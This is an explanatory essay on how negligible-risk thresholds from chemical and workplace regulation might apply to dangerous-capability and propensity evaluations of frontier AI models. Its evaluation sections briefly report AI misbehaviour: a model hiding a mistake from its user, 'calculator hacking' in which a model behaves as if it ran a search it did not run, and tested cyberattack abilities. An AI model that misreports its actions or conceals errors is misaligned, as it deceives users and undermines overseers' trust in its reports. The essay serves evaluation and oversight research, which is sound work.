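# De minimis thresholds for dangerous capability findings in frontier AI evaluations

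## What it means for a risk or a test result to be negligible

A de minimis threshold is a level below which people set aside a risk, or a finding about a risk, without further action. The name comes from a Latin legal maxim, and regulators of chemicals, workplaces and nuclear plants have set such thresholds for decades. Developers and governments now test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone acquire a biological weapon, and for harmful tendencies, such as deceiving a user. These tests produce many small numbers, and someone has to decide which of them matter, much as regulators have done for other risks.

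A test figure alone doesn't show how large a risk is. Suppose that in one test a model completes 2 of the 100 steps of a dangerous task, and in another a model misbehaves once in 50,000 sessions, perhaps by hiding a mistake from its user. For the first result, it would help to know which two steps the model completed and how hard the testers worked to get a third. The two might be opening moves that anyone can look up, or they might be the steps that defeat most human attackers. For the second, it would help to know how much damage one instance does and how many sessions there will be. At that rate, a service with 100 million sessions a day would see about 2,000 instances daily.

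### Risk and its units

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) follows the international standards in defining risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives expected harm. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing ten people and a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing a thousand both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year, so a low likelihood alone does not make a risk negligible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that a system is safe, states that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Read literally, that would forbid every deployment, since nobody can prove that a chance is exactly zero, but the paper concludes only that such cases call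 for rigorous assessment of the system in its context.

Individual risk is the chance that a specified person comes to harm in a stated period. Analysts sometimes measure it in micromorts, which are one-in-a-million chances of death. A parachute jump carries about eight. Societal risk is the chance of events that harm many people at once, stated by frequency and size. Suppose 10,000 people live around a plant, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it every year. If the danger is slow poisoning, about one resident dies per century on average. If the only danger is an explosion that would kill all 10,000, almost certainly nobody dies in any given century, but everyone dies about once in a million years. Individual risk and expected deaths are the same in both cases, yet few people would regulate the two plants alike. Many safety regulators therefore set limits on combinations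 of accident frequency and death toll.

Dangerous-capability tests mostly concern societal harms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk by the size of the event, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

Every such figure also needs a denominator. A one-in-a-million risk over a seventy-year life is about one in 70 million a year, while a one-in-a-million risk every year adds up to about 70 in a million over that life. "One in a million", a figure long used in cancer regulation, is therefore ambiguous by a factor of seventy unless the period is stated. Koessler and colleagues report that, under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.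 Some AI evaluators count by scenario, others by interaction or conversational turn. One misbehaviour in 50,000 sessions is a lower rate than one in 50,000 turns, because a session can hold many turns.

Absolute risk is the level itself, and relative risk is the ratio between two levels. A change can be large by one measure and small by the other. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports rates of bad responses in ChatGPT before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1. Extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns, an eighteenfold increase by the paper's smoothed count, but this added only about two bad responses per 100,000. Disallowed sexual content fell from 69.4 to 53.0, a factor of only 1.3, but this removed about sixteen. Which change matters more depends on how much harm one extremist response can do.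 Neither the ratio nor the difference measures that. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes a judgement by the developer Anthropic that covers both absolute and relative risk. Anthropic judged the risk of significant harm from misaligned actions by its model Claude Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

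Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. AI developers rely heavily on this measure, but it is only as good as its baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that companies have compared their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. It warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the baseline rises with each release and nobody notices the total increase. If each release added 10 per cent to the risk of the one before, and reviewers accepted each increase as negligible, ten releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

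### Four judgements in one word

The term "de minimis" comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles." *De Minimis*, an encyclopedia entry by Lehman and Phelps, describes it as a doctrine by which a court refuses to consider trifling matters. In *Neville v. Frary* (1914), the Supreme Court of Connecticut heard a complaint about a $6 item in a judgment of nearly $1,000 and held that it would not disturb the judgment over that item, even if the trial court had wrongly allowed it.

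The case was easy because the court knew the exact amount, the amount could not grow, and six dollars was small for both sides. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham discussed a harder case in *Of the Influence of Time and Place in Matters of Legislation*. English courts of equity turned away claims of ten pounds or less, citing the maxim. The courts called the sum a trifle, but they did not bear the loss, and Bentham objected that ten pounds could support a family for half a year.

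The justices in Connecticut judged only that an error of known size did not warrant action. An engineer or AI developer who calls something negligible may be making any of four judgements, and most of the trouble starts when people shift from one to another.

A risk may be too small to detect, which depends on the sensitivity of the test and not on the severity of the harm. Williams and colleagues calculated a detection limit before they examined live traffic from a later model, GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 responses. They then calculated how common a behaviour must be for the chance of fewer than ten appearances to fall to 0.5 per cent. The answer was 0.00286 per cent, or roughly one response in 35,000, whether the behaviour is a rude remark or an act of sabotage. A new misbehaviour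 that occurs in one in 50,000 responses is below this limit. The sample would contain fourteen cases on average, but about one time in nine it would contain fewer than ten, so the audit might miss it.

Calling a risk too small to study is a judgement about where to spend attention. Regulators make this judgement using screening levels, values that separate the risks that deserve a closer look from those that can wait. A risk below a screening level has lower priority, but nobody has found it to be safe.

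A risk may be acceptable because of the benefit that comes with it. Koessler and colleagues leave benefits out of their definition of risk and consider them only when someone chooses how much risk to take. An acceptable risk can be large, as when a patient agrees to major surgery, and even a tiny risk can be unacceptable if it brings no benefit. Regulators in some industries call intermediate risks "tolerable" and attach conditions to them.

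Finally, a risk may not be significant enough to compel action. Some laws require a regulator to show that a risk is significant before imposing a rule, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants action. A risk that has not been shown to be significant may be trivial or only unproven.

Suppose a developer's audit fails to find a behaviour. An engineer writes "not detected", a manager takes that to mean "negligible", and a press officer writes "safe". Nobody has lied, but each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence.

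### Capability and propensity evaluations

The result of 2 steps in 100 comes from a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do when testers make it try. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition: a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". Testers see only performance, what the model does in the test, which can differ from competence, the ability itself. They close the gap as best they can through elicitation, which uses prompting, tools and training to bring out a model's full ability. *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding AI tests in a theory of capability, criticizes evaluators for routinely treating the score as a measurement of the capability without specifying what the capability is.

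For example, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed 22 steps on average and the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps. The institute also stated the computing budget for each attempt and said it expected a larger budget to improve the results, since scores of this sort depend on the effort put into the test.

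The finding of misbehaviour in one session out of 50,000 would come from a propensity evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do. In PropensityBench, a benchmark that Scale AI describes on its website, the score is the share of scenarios in which a model chooses the harmful action. Testers measure it with no pressure and again under maximum pressure, so a model has more than one propensity score. System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives, also shift its propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) sets out a procedure in which researchers use them to move the propensity up and down a scale before scoring the model's answers. Williams and colleagues use real conversations with an older model instead of invented scenarios. They have the new model write the next reply and count how often that reply goes wrong.

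Harm depends on both a model's abilities and its tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that a model with excellent communication skills but little inclination to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of safety research priorities, says that judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm requires knowing the system's propensity to use it. That holds best where the model acts on its own. Where a criminal directs it, the criminal supplies the inclination, and the model's tendencies matter mainly because they affect how readily it refuses.

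Developers run both kinds of test on their own models and publish the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview covers capabilities, cybersecurity, alignment and the model's welfare. Outside organizations also contribute to testing. The AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of the software tasks that models can complete. Specialist groups such as SecureBio supply biology tests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A careful evaluator reports the score, how the testers set up the model, and how human experts and earlier models did on the same tasks.

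These results inform decisions about whether to release a model and to whom, which safeguards to add, how tightly to guard the model against theft, and whether to test further. A finding is decision-relevant if it should change one of these decisions. Some of them come before any public release, because companies often use their newest models internally first. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release.

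### Thresholds on risks and thresholds on evidence

AI governance uses three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a model gets extra scrutiny, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act. A capability threshold is a specified level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled but the hardest to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Company frameworks therefore mostly use capability thresholds.

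When a regulator declares a dose of some chemical trivial, someone has estimated the harm, at least roughly, and the regulator has applied a threshold to that risk. An AI evaluator who sets aside a score of 2 out of 100 is applying a threshold to a piece of evidence, and can do so even if nobody has estimated the harm. Developers already do this formally. The items that the Future of Life Institute lists in their reports include "rule-out" thresholds, which are scores below which a developer treats a capability as absent.

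This second use is harder to defend, because both a harmless model and a capable model in a test that is badly built or stops too early can score low. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed every attempt at another of the AI Security Institute's simulations, an attack on the computers that run industrial equipment. The institute cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness in that field, since the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the exercise. The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that by May a newer version of the model had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the security firm Irregular, describes a similar jump. The best models of the day scored near zero on the firm's hardest tasks until the middle of 2025 and roughly 60 per cent by late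 autumn.

Low misbehaviour rates can mislead in the same way. Williams and colleagues tracked "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. They used a simulation to estimate GPT-5.4's rate at 1.7 per 100,000 turns. The rate in actual use was 35.2 per 100,000, and they traced most of the error to differences between their test environment and the live product.

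## How one in a million became the cancer standard

A threshold on risk requires an estimate of the harm, and in the 1950s nobody could make one for small doses of a carcinogen, so Congress set the limit at zero. Under the Delaney Clause of 1958, no food additive could count as safe at any dose if it caused cancer "when ingested by man or animal". In *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, Rodricks (2019), a scientist who worked on cancer rules at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), writes that perhaps the most important testimony was a statement from the National Cancer Institute that no one could tell how much or how little of a carcinogen it took to produce cancer in a human being.

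In the 1960s Congress made an exception for animal drugs, allowing carcinogenic ones in livestock as long as government-approved tests found "no residue" in the meat, milk or eggs. Farmers had been giving cattle diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that made them grow faster, since about 1950. As Cooper (1985), a former chief counsel of the FDA, explains in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, a test that finds no residue shows only that the food contains less than the test can detect. Congress's limit of zero was therefore in practice the smallest amount that tests could detect, and it fell whenever chemists improved their methods.

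The FDA had similar trouble with aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen that mould produces on peanuts and other crops. Nobody adds aflatoxin to food on purpose, so the Delaney Clause did not apply, but the agency still based its limit on the lowest level that chemists could detect. That was 30 parts per billion at first and 20 in the early 1970s. By 1972 chemists could detect 2, and a limit at that level would have condemned a very large share of some crops, peanuts above all, even though they were no more dangerous than before. Rodricks also saw that the policy could permit more of a potent carcinogen in food than of a weak one if the potent one was harder to detect.

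### A number out of a hat

Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller turned up in American cranberries, and the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare advised people not to buy any that year. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) reports that the Secretary then asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe, and at what levels. Nathan Mantel, a statistician at the institute, and his colleague William Bryan published a method in 1961 for calculating "virtually safe" doses. For the purposes of discussion, they defined safe as a 1-in-100-million chance of developing cancer. Mantel replied "We just pulled it out of a hat" when someone asked how he had chosen the figure.

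No experiment could measure a risk that small. *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s* (Crump, 2018) describes a typical animal test with about 50 animals at each dose. Even if tumours develop in equal numbers, in 10 of 50 dosed animals and 10 of 50 undosed ones, the result is compatible with an added risk of 8 per cent, 80,000 times one in a million. Mantel and Bryan therefore started from high doses, where the effect was large enough to see, and extended a curve down to lower doses.

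Mantel and Bryan assumed that each tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk one standard deviation further out along the tail of a bell curve. Take a chemical that gives tumours to an extra 10 per cent of animals at a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) a day. A 10 per cent risk lies 1.28 standard deviations from the middle of the curve, and a 1-in-100-million risk lies 5.61. The difference is 4.33, so the dose has to fall by a factor of 10^4.33, or about 21,000. That gives a virtually safe dose of roughly 0.00005 mg/kg a day, which they would have lowered further to allow for chance in the data.

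In 1973 the FDA proposed using a version of this method to define "no residue." It would calculate a virtually safe level for each drug and require a residue test sensitive enough to detect that amount. In its Federal Register notice (1973), the agency called the level "arbitrary but conservative" and gave 1 in 100 million as an example. It also planned to adjust for diet, because people eat turkey kidneys much less often than beef.

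Four years later the FDA changed the figure to one in a million, as its general counsel, Peter Hutt, had proposed. Rodricks describes this as a policy choice, not a scientific one. The change attracted little debate. By Kelly's count, the FDA received only two comments on its proposed rules, although it had specifically asked the public about the threshold. *One in a Million* (Dini 2000) lists everyday activities that add one in a million to a person's chance of death, such as smoking 1.4 cigarettes or travelling 300 miles by car. The FDA's figure, by contrast, covered a whole lifetime of exposure.

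### The straight line

The FDA's change from 1 in 100 million to one in a million did not make the standard a hundred times laxer, because the agency also changed the curve it used to estimate risk at low doses. It now drew a straight line from the animal results down to zero, so half the dose meant half the added risk. Rodricks dates both changes to 1977, while the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* cites a notice from 1979.

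For the same chemical, a dose of 1 mg/kg a day carries an added risk of 1 in 10. One in a million is 100,000 times smaller, so the dose must be 100,000 times smaller too, or 0.00001 mg/kg a day. A 70 kg adult could take in 0.7 micrograms a day for life. The Mantel-Bryan curve, before its allowance for chance, gave about 0.00005 mg/kg a day for a risk of 1 in 100 million. In this example, the one-in-a-million threshold looks a hundred times laxer but permits only about a fifth of the dose, because a risk threshold means little without a fixed method for converting dose into risk.

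The straight line assumes that even the smallest dose adds some risk. One argument for this is that cancer can start from a mutation in a single cell. Another, from a 1970s paper by Crump and colleagues, starts with the cancers that people would get anyway. If a chemical adds to a process already under way in the body, even a trace adds to that background. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so a small addition raises the risk in proportion to the dose.

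Neither argument covers every carcinogen. Some probably act only above a certain dose, and several of Rodricks's colleagues suspected that the sweetener saccharin was one of them. Assuming such a threshold can greatly change the result. *Derivation of a no‐significant‐risk‐level for tetrabromobisphenol A* (2018) assumes one for a flame retardant and arrives at an intake of 20 mg a day, about 90 times the figure that a straight-line dose-response model gives for the same tumours. Most of the gap comes from the assumption.

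Regulators treat the straight-line result as an upper bound: the true risk is probably lower and could be zero, partly because real dose-response curves often bend. Crump gives an example in which 5, 4, 7 and 35 of 50 animals develop tumours at doses of 0, 25, 50 and 100. Tumour numbers change little until the highest dose, and the best-fitting curve rises at low doses with the cube of the dose. If the chemical in the earlier example behaved like that, a one-in-a-million risk would correspond to about 0.02 mg/kg a day, some 2,000 times the straight-line dose. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which adopted a straight line for its own cancer estimates, also allowed for chance by using, for several years, the steepest low-dose line compatible with the data at 95 per cent confidence.

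The bound does not account for the possibility that people are more sensitive than rats, or that agencies may derive different potencies from similar data. For NDMA, a contaminant in some batches of the blood-pressure drug valsartan, California estimates a potency of 16 per mg/kg a day and the EPA 51, both based on liver tumours in female rats. *Estimated Cancer Risks Associated with Nitrosamine Contamination in Commonly Used Medications* (2021) estimates that taking one contaminated tablet a day for six years adds a cancer risk of 40 in 100,000 using California's figure and 126 in 100,000 using the EPA's.

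### What became of "no residue"

The FDA applied its new standard to DES in 1979. Experts for the industry argued that the residues in meat added an insignificant amount to the oestrogen that cattle and people produce naturally. The agency found the evidence for this inadequate, estimated that detectable residues carried a risk well above the level it considered negligible, and banned the drug from animal production.

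The general rule took much longer. Cooper wrote in 1985 that the FDA had still not made it final, partly because the data requirements seemed "wildly impractical" for most of the products concerned. The final version, issued in 1987, required sensitive tests but also allowed the FDA to declare "no residue" even when an approved test had found some, provided the amount corresponded to a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million. In 1995 the Justice Department objected that there cannot be "no residue" if a test has detected one, however insignificant.

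The FDA gave way, as *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002) explains, but it kept the one-in-a-million figure for a different purpose. A company must now supply a test sensitive enough to detect the amount of residue that corresponds to a one-in-a-million risk, and that test must find nothing. The figure is still in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Developers of AI tests could use a risk figure in the same way, to decide how sensitive a test must be before a clean result counts as evidence.

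### From screening level to target

The one-in-a-million standard spread beyond animal drugs to pesticides, incinerators and polluted groundwater, and people forgot where it came from. In 1991 Kelly, a toxicology consultant, informally surveyed the White House, the EPA, the FDA, Greenpeace and two former heads of the EPA by telephone. None of the officials she spoke to at agencies that used the figure knew its basis. One respondent thought it was the chance of being hit by lightning, and another had assumed that people chose it because it "sounded like such a nice phrase". Someone at a federal agency told her, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." Kelly eventually traced the figure to the FDA's notices, so a record of its origin did exist.

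Kelly's main complaint is that agencies began using the number for a different purpose. The FDA had introduced it as an "essentially zero" risk, a screening level below which the agency would look no further. According to Kelly, the FDA specifically said this was not the same as an acceptable level of residues in meat. Other agencies later treated it as the maximum acceptable risk. In Kelly's analogy, if nobody could measure whether a car was completely still, an official might reasonably count anything below one mile an hour as stopped, but that would not make one mile an hour the fastest safe speed on a highway.

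If one in a million is a screening level, a risk of 1 in 100,000 deserves a closer look, but if it is a maximum, that risk is ten times too high. Kelly's account simplifies the history slightly, because the FDA's figure was also a maximum for the drugs it covered, and DES failed to meet it. But the FDA had a particular reason to be strict, since the Delaney Clause demanded zero and the agency needed a figure to stand in for it. Farmers could also stop using a drug, whereas contaminated soil is already in the ground and removing the last traces can be very expensive.

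Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, has used the number in both ways. Its 1990 rules describe lifetime risks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million as generally acceptable, and officials may accept higher risks in some circumstances. One in a million is only the "point of departure", where officials start before considering site conditions. Kelly found that many federal and state guidelines nevertheless recommended or required it as the goal. At the time, estimates of the cost of cleaning up every designated site in the country ran as high as a trillion dollars.

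The benefit of such a clean-up depends on how many people the site affects. If 10,000 people live nearby and each has a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000, the site will cause about one cancer over seventy years. Cutting the risk to one in a million would prevent nearly all of that expected harm. But if 330 million people eat a food additive, a lifetime risk of one in a million means about 330 extra cancers. The same limit on individual risk can therefore be very strict for a neighbourhood and much less strict for a national food supply.

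### What regulators accepted in practice

Federal agencies often accepted cancer risks much higher than one in a million. Travis and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer Risk Management*, compiled 132 regulatory decisions for which someone had estimated the cancer risk before regulation. They looked for two levels in the data: a de minimis risk and a "de manifestis" risk, one so obvious that a person of ordinary intelligence would recognize it. According to Kelly, they concluded that the de facto acceptable risk was approximately 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than one in a million.

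A 1988 follow-up study, summarized by the National Academies, examined the risks that remained after regulation. For 70 per cent of the carcinogens, the remaining lifetime risk was above one in a million, and for 30 per cent it was above 1 in 10,000. These numbers describe what agencies did but do not prove that they were right, since an agency may leave a risk in place because no affordable technology can remove it. The 132 decisions are also a selective sample, because they include only chemicals that had raised enough concern for someone to estimate their risk.

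Regulators have sometimes accepted risks above one in a million. The FDA accepted an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 from PCBs, a group of industrial pollutants, in fish, because the contamination was everywhere and fish was a useful source of protein. For benzene, regulators tolerated about 1 in 1,000 for the most exposed people when the expected number of extra cancers in the whole population was insignificant. Some differences are harder to justify, such as those among the EPA's various rules on arsenic, where Kelly reports that target risks differed by a factor of a million.

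After a 1987 court ruling on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, the EPA adopted a policy on toxic air pollutants that combined the two best-known risk figures. A lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for the most exposed person, and a margin of safety should then bring the risk down to no more than one in a million for as many people as possible. Under such a policy, a family living beside a factory might face a risk of 1 in 20,000 while almost everyone else in the county faced less than one in a million.

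The EPA has repeatedly refused to adopt a single acceptable risk for all its programmes, but the National Academies observe that the agency almost never regulates risks below one in a million and almost always regulates those above 1 in 10,000. Figures used elsewhere also vary. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013) quotes World Health Organization guidance that gives one in a million as an example of a negligible risk, and an American expert panel that gives 1 in 100,000 as an example of a de minimis one.

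### Chemicals that nobody has tested

Every calculation so far needs results from animal tests, which do not exist for many of the chemicals that reach food in tiny amounts. Rulis (1987) describes this problem for food packaging. American law defines food additives broadly enough to include substances that migrate from a wrapper into food, and chemists had learned to detect some of these at a few parts per billion. A full set of cancer tests for every substance found at trace levels would have been expensive and probably prevented little harm.

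Toxicologists responded with the threshold of toxicological concern, the intake below which a chemical does not need its own tests. The FDA adopted a version for food packaging in 1995. The agency can exempt a substance that makes up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet, unless the substance is a known carcinogen or has a chemical structure that suggests it might be one. For someone who eats and drinks 3 kg a day, the limit is 1.5 micrograms a day.

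The statistical evidence for this comes from several hundred chemicals that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers used a straight line to estimate the dose of each that would carry a one-in-a-million cancer risk, then looked at how widely those doses varied. Even if an untested chemical turned out to be a carcinogen, it would probably not be among the most potent.

Toxicologists often express a carcinogen's potency as the daily dose that gives tumours to half the animals tested. *Carcinogenic risk of food additive AF-2 banned in Japan* (2023) explains that dividing this dose by 50,000 gives the dose for a risk of 1 in 100,000, assuming risk is proportional to dose. Dividing it by 500,000 therefore gives the dose for a risk of one in a million. An intake of 1.5 micrograms a day is about 0.00002 mg/kg for a 70 kg adult, so the risk at that intake stays below one in a million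 for any carcinogen that needs more than about 11 mg/kg a day to give half the animals tumours.

Some carcinogens are far more potent than that. California's estimate of NDMA's potency implies that 1.5 micrograms a day for life would carry a cancer risk of about 1 in 3,000. Toxicologists therefore exclude NDMA's chemical family, the nitrosamines, from the threshold, along with substances that resemble aflatoxin. They use a similar method for harms other than cancer. They group tested chemicals by structure, find a dose at which about 95 per cent of the chemicals in each group were harmless, and divide it by 100.

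This exemption depends on how well the tested chemicals represent the untested ones. It also treats each chemical separately, although a person may swallow traces of many at once. An equivalent for AI would need a record of the harm done by hundreds of comparable models, and developers have no such record.

### The case for an arbitrary number

The figure's origin is embarrassing, but any line on a continuous scale is somewhat arbitrary, and a risk of one in a million is not different in kind from one in 900,000. Much of the argument for a fixed number is that it reduces officials' workload. Officials had once thought of carcinogens as rare and potent. They came to see them as common and very unequal in strength, and deciding each case from scratch began to look too cumbersome, as the National Academies explain in an earlier volume. A published number also lets companies know what evidence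 to bring, and it makes it harder for an agency to relax its standards quietly for a favoured product.

Rodricks accepts most of the scientific criticism. Several curves can fit the same animal results equally well yet differ enormously at the doses people receive. He defends risk estimates by comparing them with the alternatives of banning every trace or letting the sensitivity of a laboratory method set the limit. Neither alternative measured how well the public was protected. Shrader-Frechette (2024), in *Finkel Johnson and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, argues that two researchers' work on eliciting judgements about the size of risks supports one in a million specifically as a de minimis level. If so, the number may be reasonable even though nobody chose it for that reason.

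These arguments do not resolve Kelly's complaint about hazardous waste. She objects more to the use of a round number where nobody had weighed the costs than to the choice of the number itself. An overly strict screening level leads to some unnecessary study, but an overly strict clean-up target may cost millions of dollars at each site for a reduction in risk that nobody could detect.

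## When a regulator must show that a risk is significant

Kelly complained that officials ordered expensive Superfund clean-ups without asking whether the remaining risk was worth removing. Workplace regulators have had to answer that question since 1980, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the benzene case. The decision required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that sets workplace safety standards, to show that a risk was significant before issuing a standard against it.

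### From 10 parts per million to 1

Benzene is a liquid found in petrol, solvents and detergents. From 1971 OSHA limited it to an average of 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air over an eight-hour day. Doctors already knew that heavy exposure damaged the blood, and by 1976 OSHA's research institute considered the link with leukaemia conclusive.

Most of that evidence came from people who had breathed far more than 10 ppm. Only one study, by Dow Chemical, suggested a link to leukaemia at lower levels. It found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2, and the three had apparently never breathed more than 9 ppm. The study did not attribute the deaths to benzene, because the three had probably worked with other carcinogens and because more heavily exposed workers had no leukaemia.

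OSHA did not think it needed better evidence, because it reasoned that benzene causes cancer, that nobody had proved any level safe, and that every exposure must therefore carry some risk. It read the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 as requiring the lowest feasible limit for such a substance. That limit was 1 ppm, the lowest level that technology could achieve without ruining the industries concerned. When OSHA invited comments on its proposal, it asked whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

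OSHA estimated the cost at about $266 million for equipment and roughly $200 million for the first year of operation. The U.S. Supreme Court read the agency's figures to mean that about 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene as a result. In the part of the oil-refining industry that makes benzene, the cost came to $82,000 for each of 300 workers.

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, which had more support than any other on the winning side but not a majority. OSHA had relied on a clause about toxic materials, under which a standard must ensure, as far as feasible, that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health". Stevens relied on the Act's definition of a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". In his view, a workplace is not unsafe merely because it carries some risk, since people drive cars and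 breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find, before issuing a permanent standard, that a significant risk existed and that a change in practices could reduce it.

Stevens worried about how far OSHA's reasoning could extend. The agency's research institute had listed 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens, and under OSHA's policy a tiny risk from any proven carcinogen could justify the strictest feasible limit. He also pointed out that OSHA had not followed its own logic. Although it denied that the law allowed a de minimis threshold, it had in effect set one at 0.5 ppm, below which it required no regular monitoring or medical examinations, largely because the benefits would have been too small to justify the cost.

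### One in a billion and one in a thousand

The plurality did not define "significant" but gave an example at each extreme. If the odds are one in a billion that someone will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2 per cent benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person "might well consider the risk significant" and act to reduce it.

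The plurality's examples of a trivial and a serious risk differ by a factor of a million. The one-in-a-million cancer standard is midway between them on a logarithmic scale, and the whole Superfund range, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, also lies between them. However, one example is the risk from a single drink, while the other is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who took eight such drinks a day for 70 years would have about 204,000 of them. If the risks simply added up, the total would be about 1 in 5,000, only five times smaller than the plurality's example of a serious risk.

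When a risk falls between the two extremes, OSHA makes the first judgement about whether it is significant. The plurality agreed with the dissent that this judgement depends "largely on policy considerations". The size of the risk is a factual matter, and OSHA had to show with substantial evidence that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presented a significant risk. It did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, even if these sometimes led it to protect workers too much.

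The freedom to use cautious assumptions matters because a strict "more likely than not" test can prevent an agency from regulating a risk whose expected harm is large. Suppose scientists think there is a 40 per cent chance that a chemical kills 10 workers in every 1,000 and a 60 per cent chance that it is harmless. The expected toll is 4 deaths per 1,000 workers, four times the upper pole of 1 in 1,000. But an agency that had to prove the chemical was more likely than not harmful, with no leeway in interpreting the data, could not regulate it.

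### Marshall's dissent

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for four dissenters, argued that the plurality had invented the threshold finding. Congress had written "material impairment", not "material risk of impairment", and he thought the difference was deliberate. A carcinogen may pose a small risk to each worker and still kill many of them. OSHA counted 629,000 exposed workers in the industries its standard covered. A career-long risk of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the plurality's higher example of 1 in 1,000, would kill about 63 of them.

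Marshall also doubted that OSHA could get the evidence it now needed. Benzene-induced leukaemia can take from two to more than twenty years to appear, and limits near 10 ppm were recent, so nobody would have direct evidence about the effects of such levels for a long time. He thought a demand for numbers would either paralyse the agency or force it to "deceive the public" with estimates based on arbitrary assumptions. Workers, he argued, would be left at risk because the science was incomplete, although Congress had passed the Act to protect them.

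The plurality replied that OSHA had not tried and failed to quantify the risk. It had rejected an industry estimate, at least partly because it believed that only absolute safety was acceptable. Marshall also claimed that Stevens's reading made the toxic-materials clause pointless. Stevens disagreed, because the clause still directs OSHA to choose a highly protective limit once it has found a significant risk.

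The two sides were closer on future cases than their language suggests. Marshall noted that if the Court would accept a very rough estimate, OSHA could issue the same limit again. Justice Lewis Powell, who joined most of the plurality opinion, would not have required OSHA to provide numbers when no known method could produce them. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the standard for a different reason. He thought Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to decide how far to pursue safety when complete safety was out of reach.

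### Two deaths in six years

OSHA rejected an industry witness's estimate that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. The plurality used OSHA's treatment of this estimate to illustrate what was wrong with the agency's findings. Two deaths in six years may seem trivial compared with hundreds of millions of dollars.

Two deaths among 30,000 workers over six years is an annual risk of 1 in 90,000 per worker. Over a 45-year working life, the risk would be 1 in 2,000, or 15 deaths among the 30,000 workers. That lifetime risk is half the upper reference point of 1 in 1,000 and 500,000 times the lower one of 1 in a billion.

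The figure is also an average, and many workers were exposed to much less than the limit. In the petrochemical industry, for example, 53 of 496 exposed workers breathed between 1 and 5 ppm, and only 7 breathed between 5 and 10. If the average among the 30,000 was 2.5 ppm and the risk was proportional to the dose, someone who spent a whole career at the legal limit of 10 ppm would face a risk of about 1 in 500, twice the upper pole. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who joined the plurality, described the question as being about such a worker.

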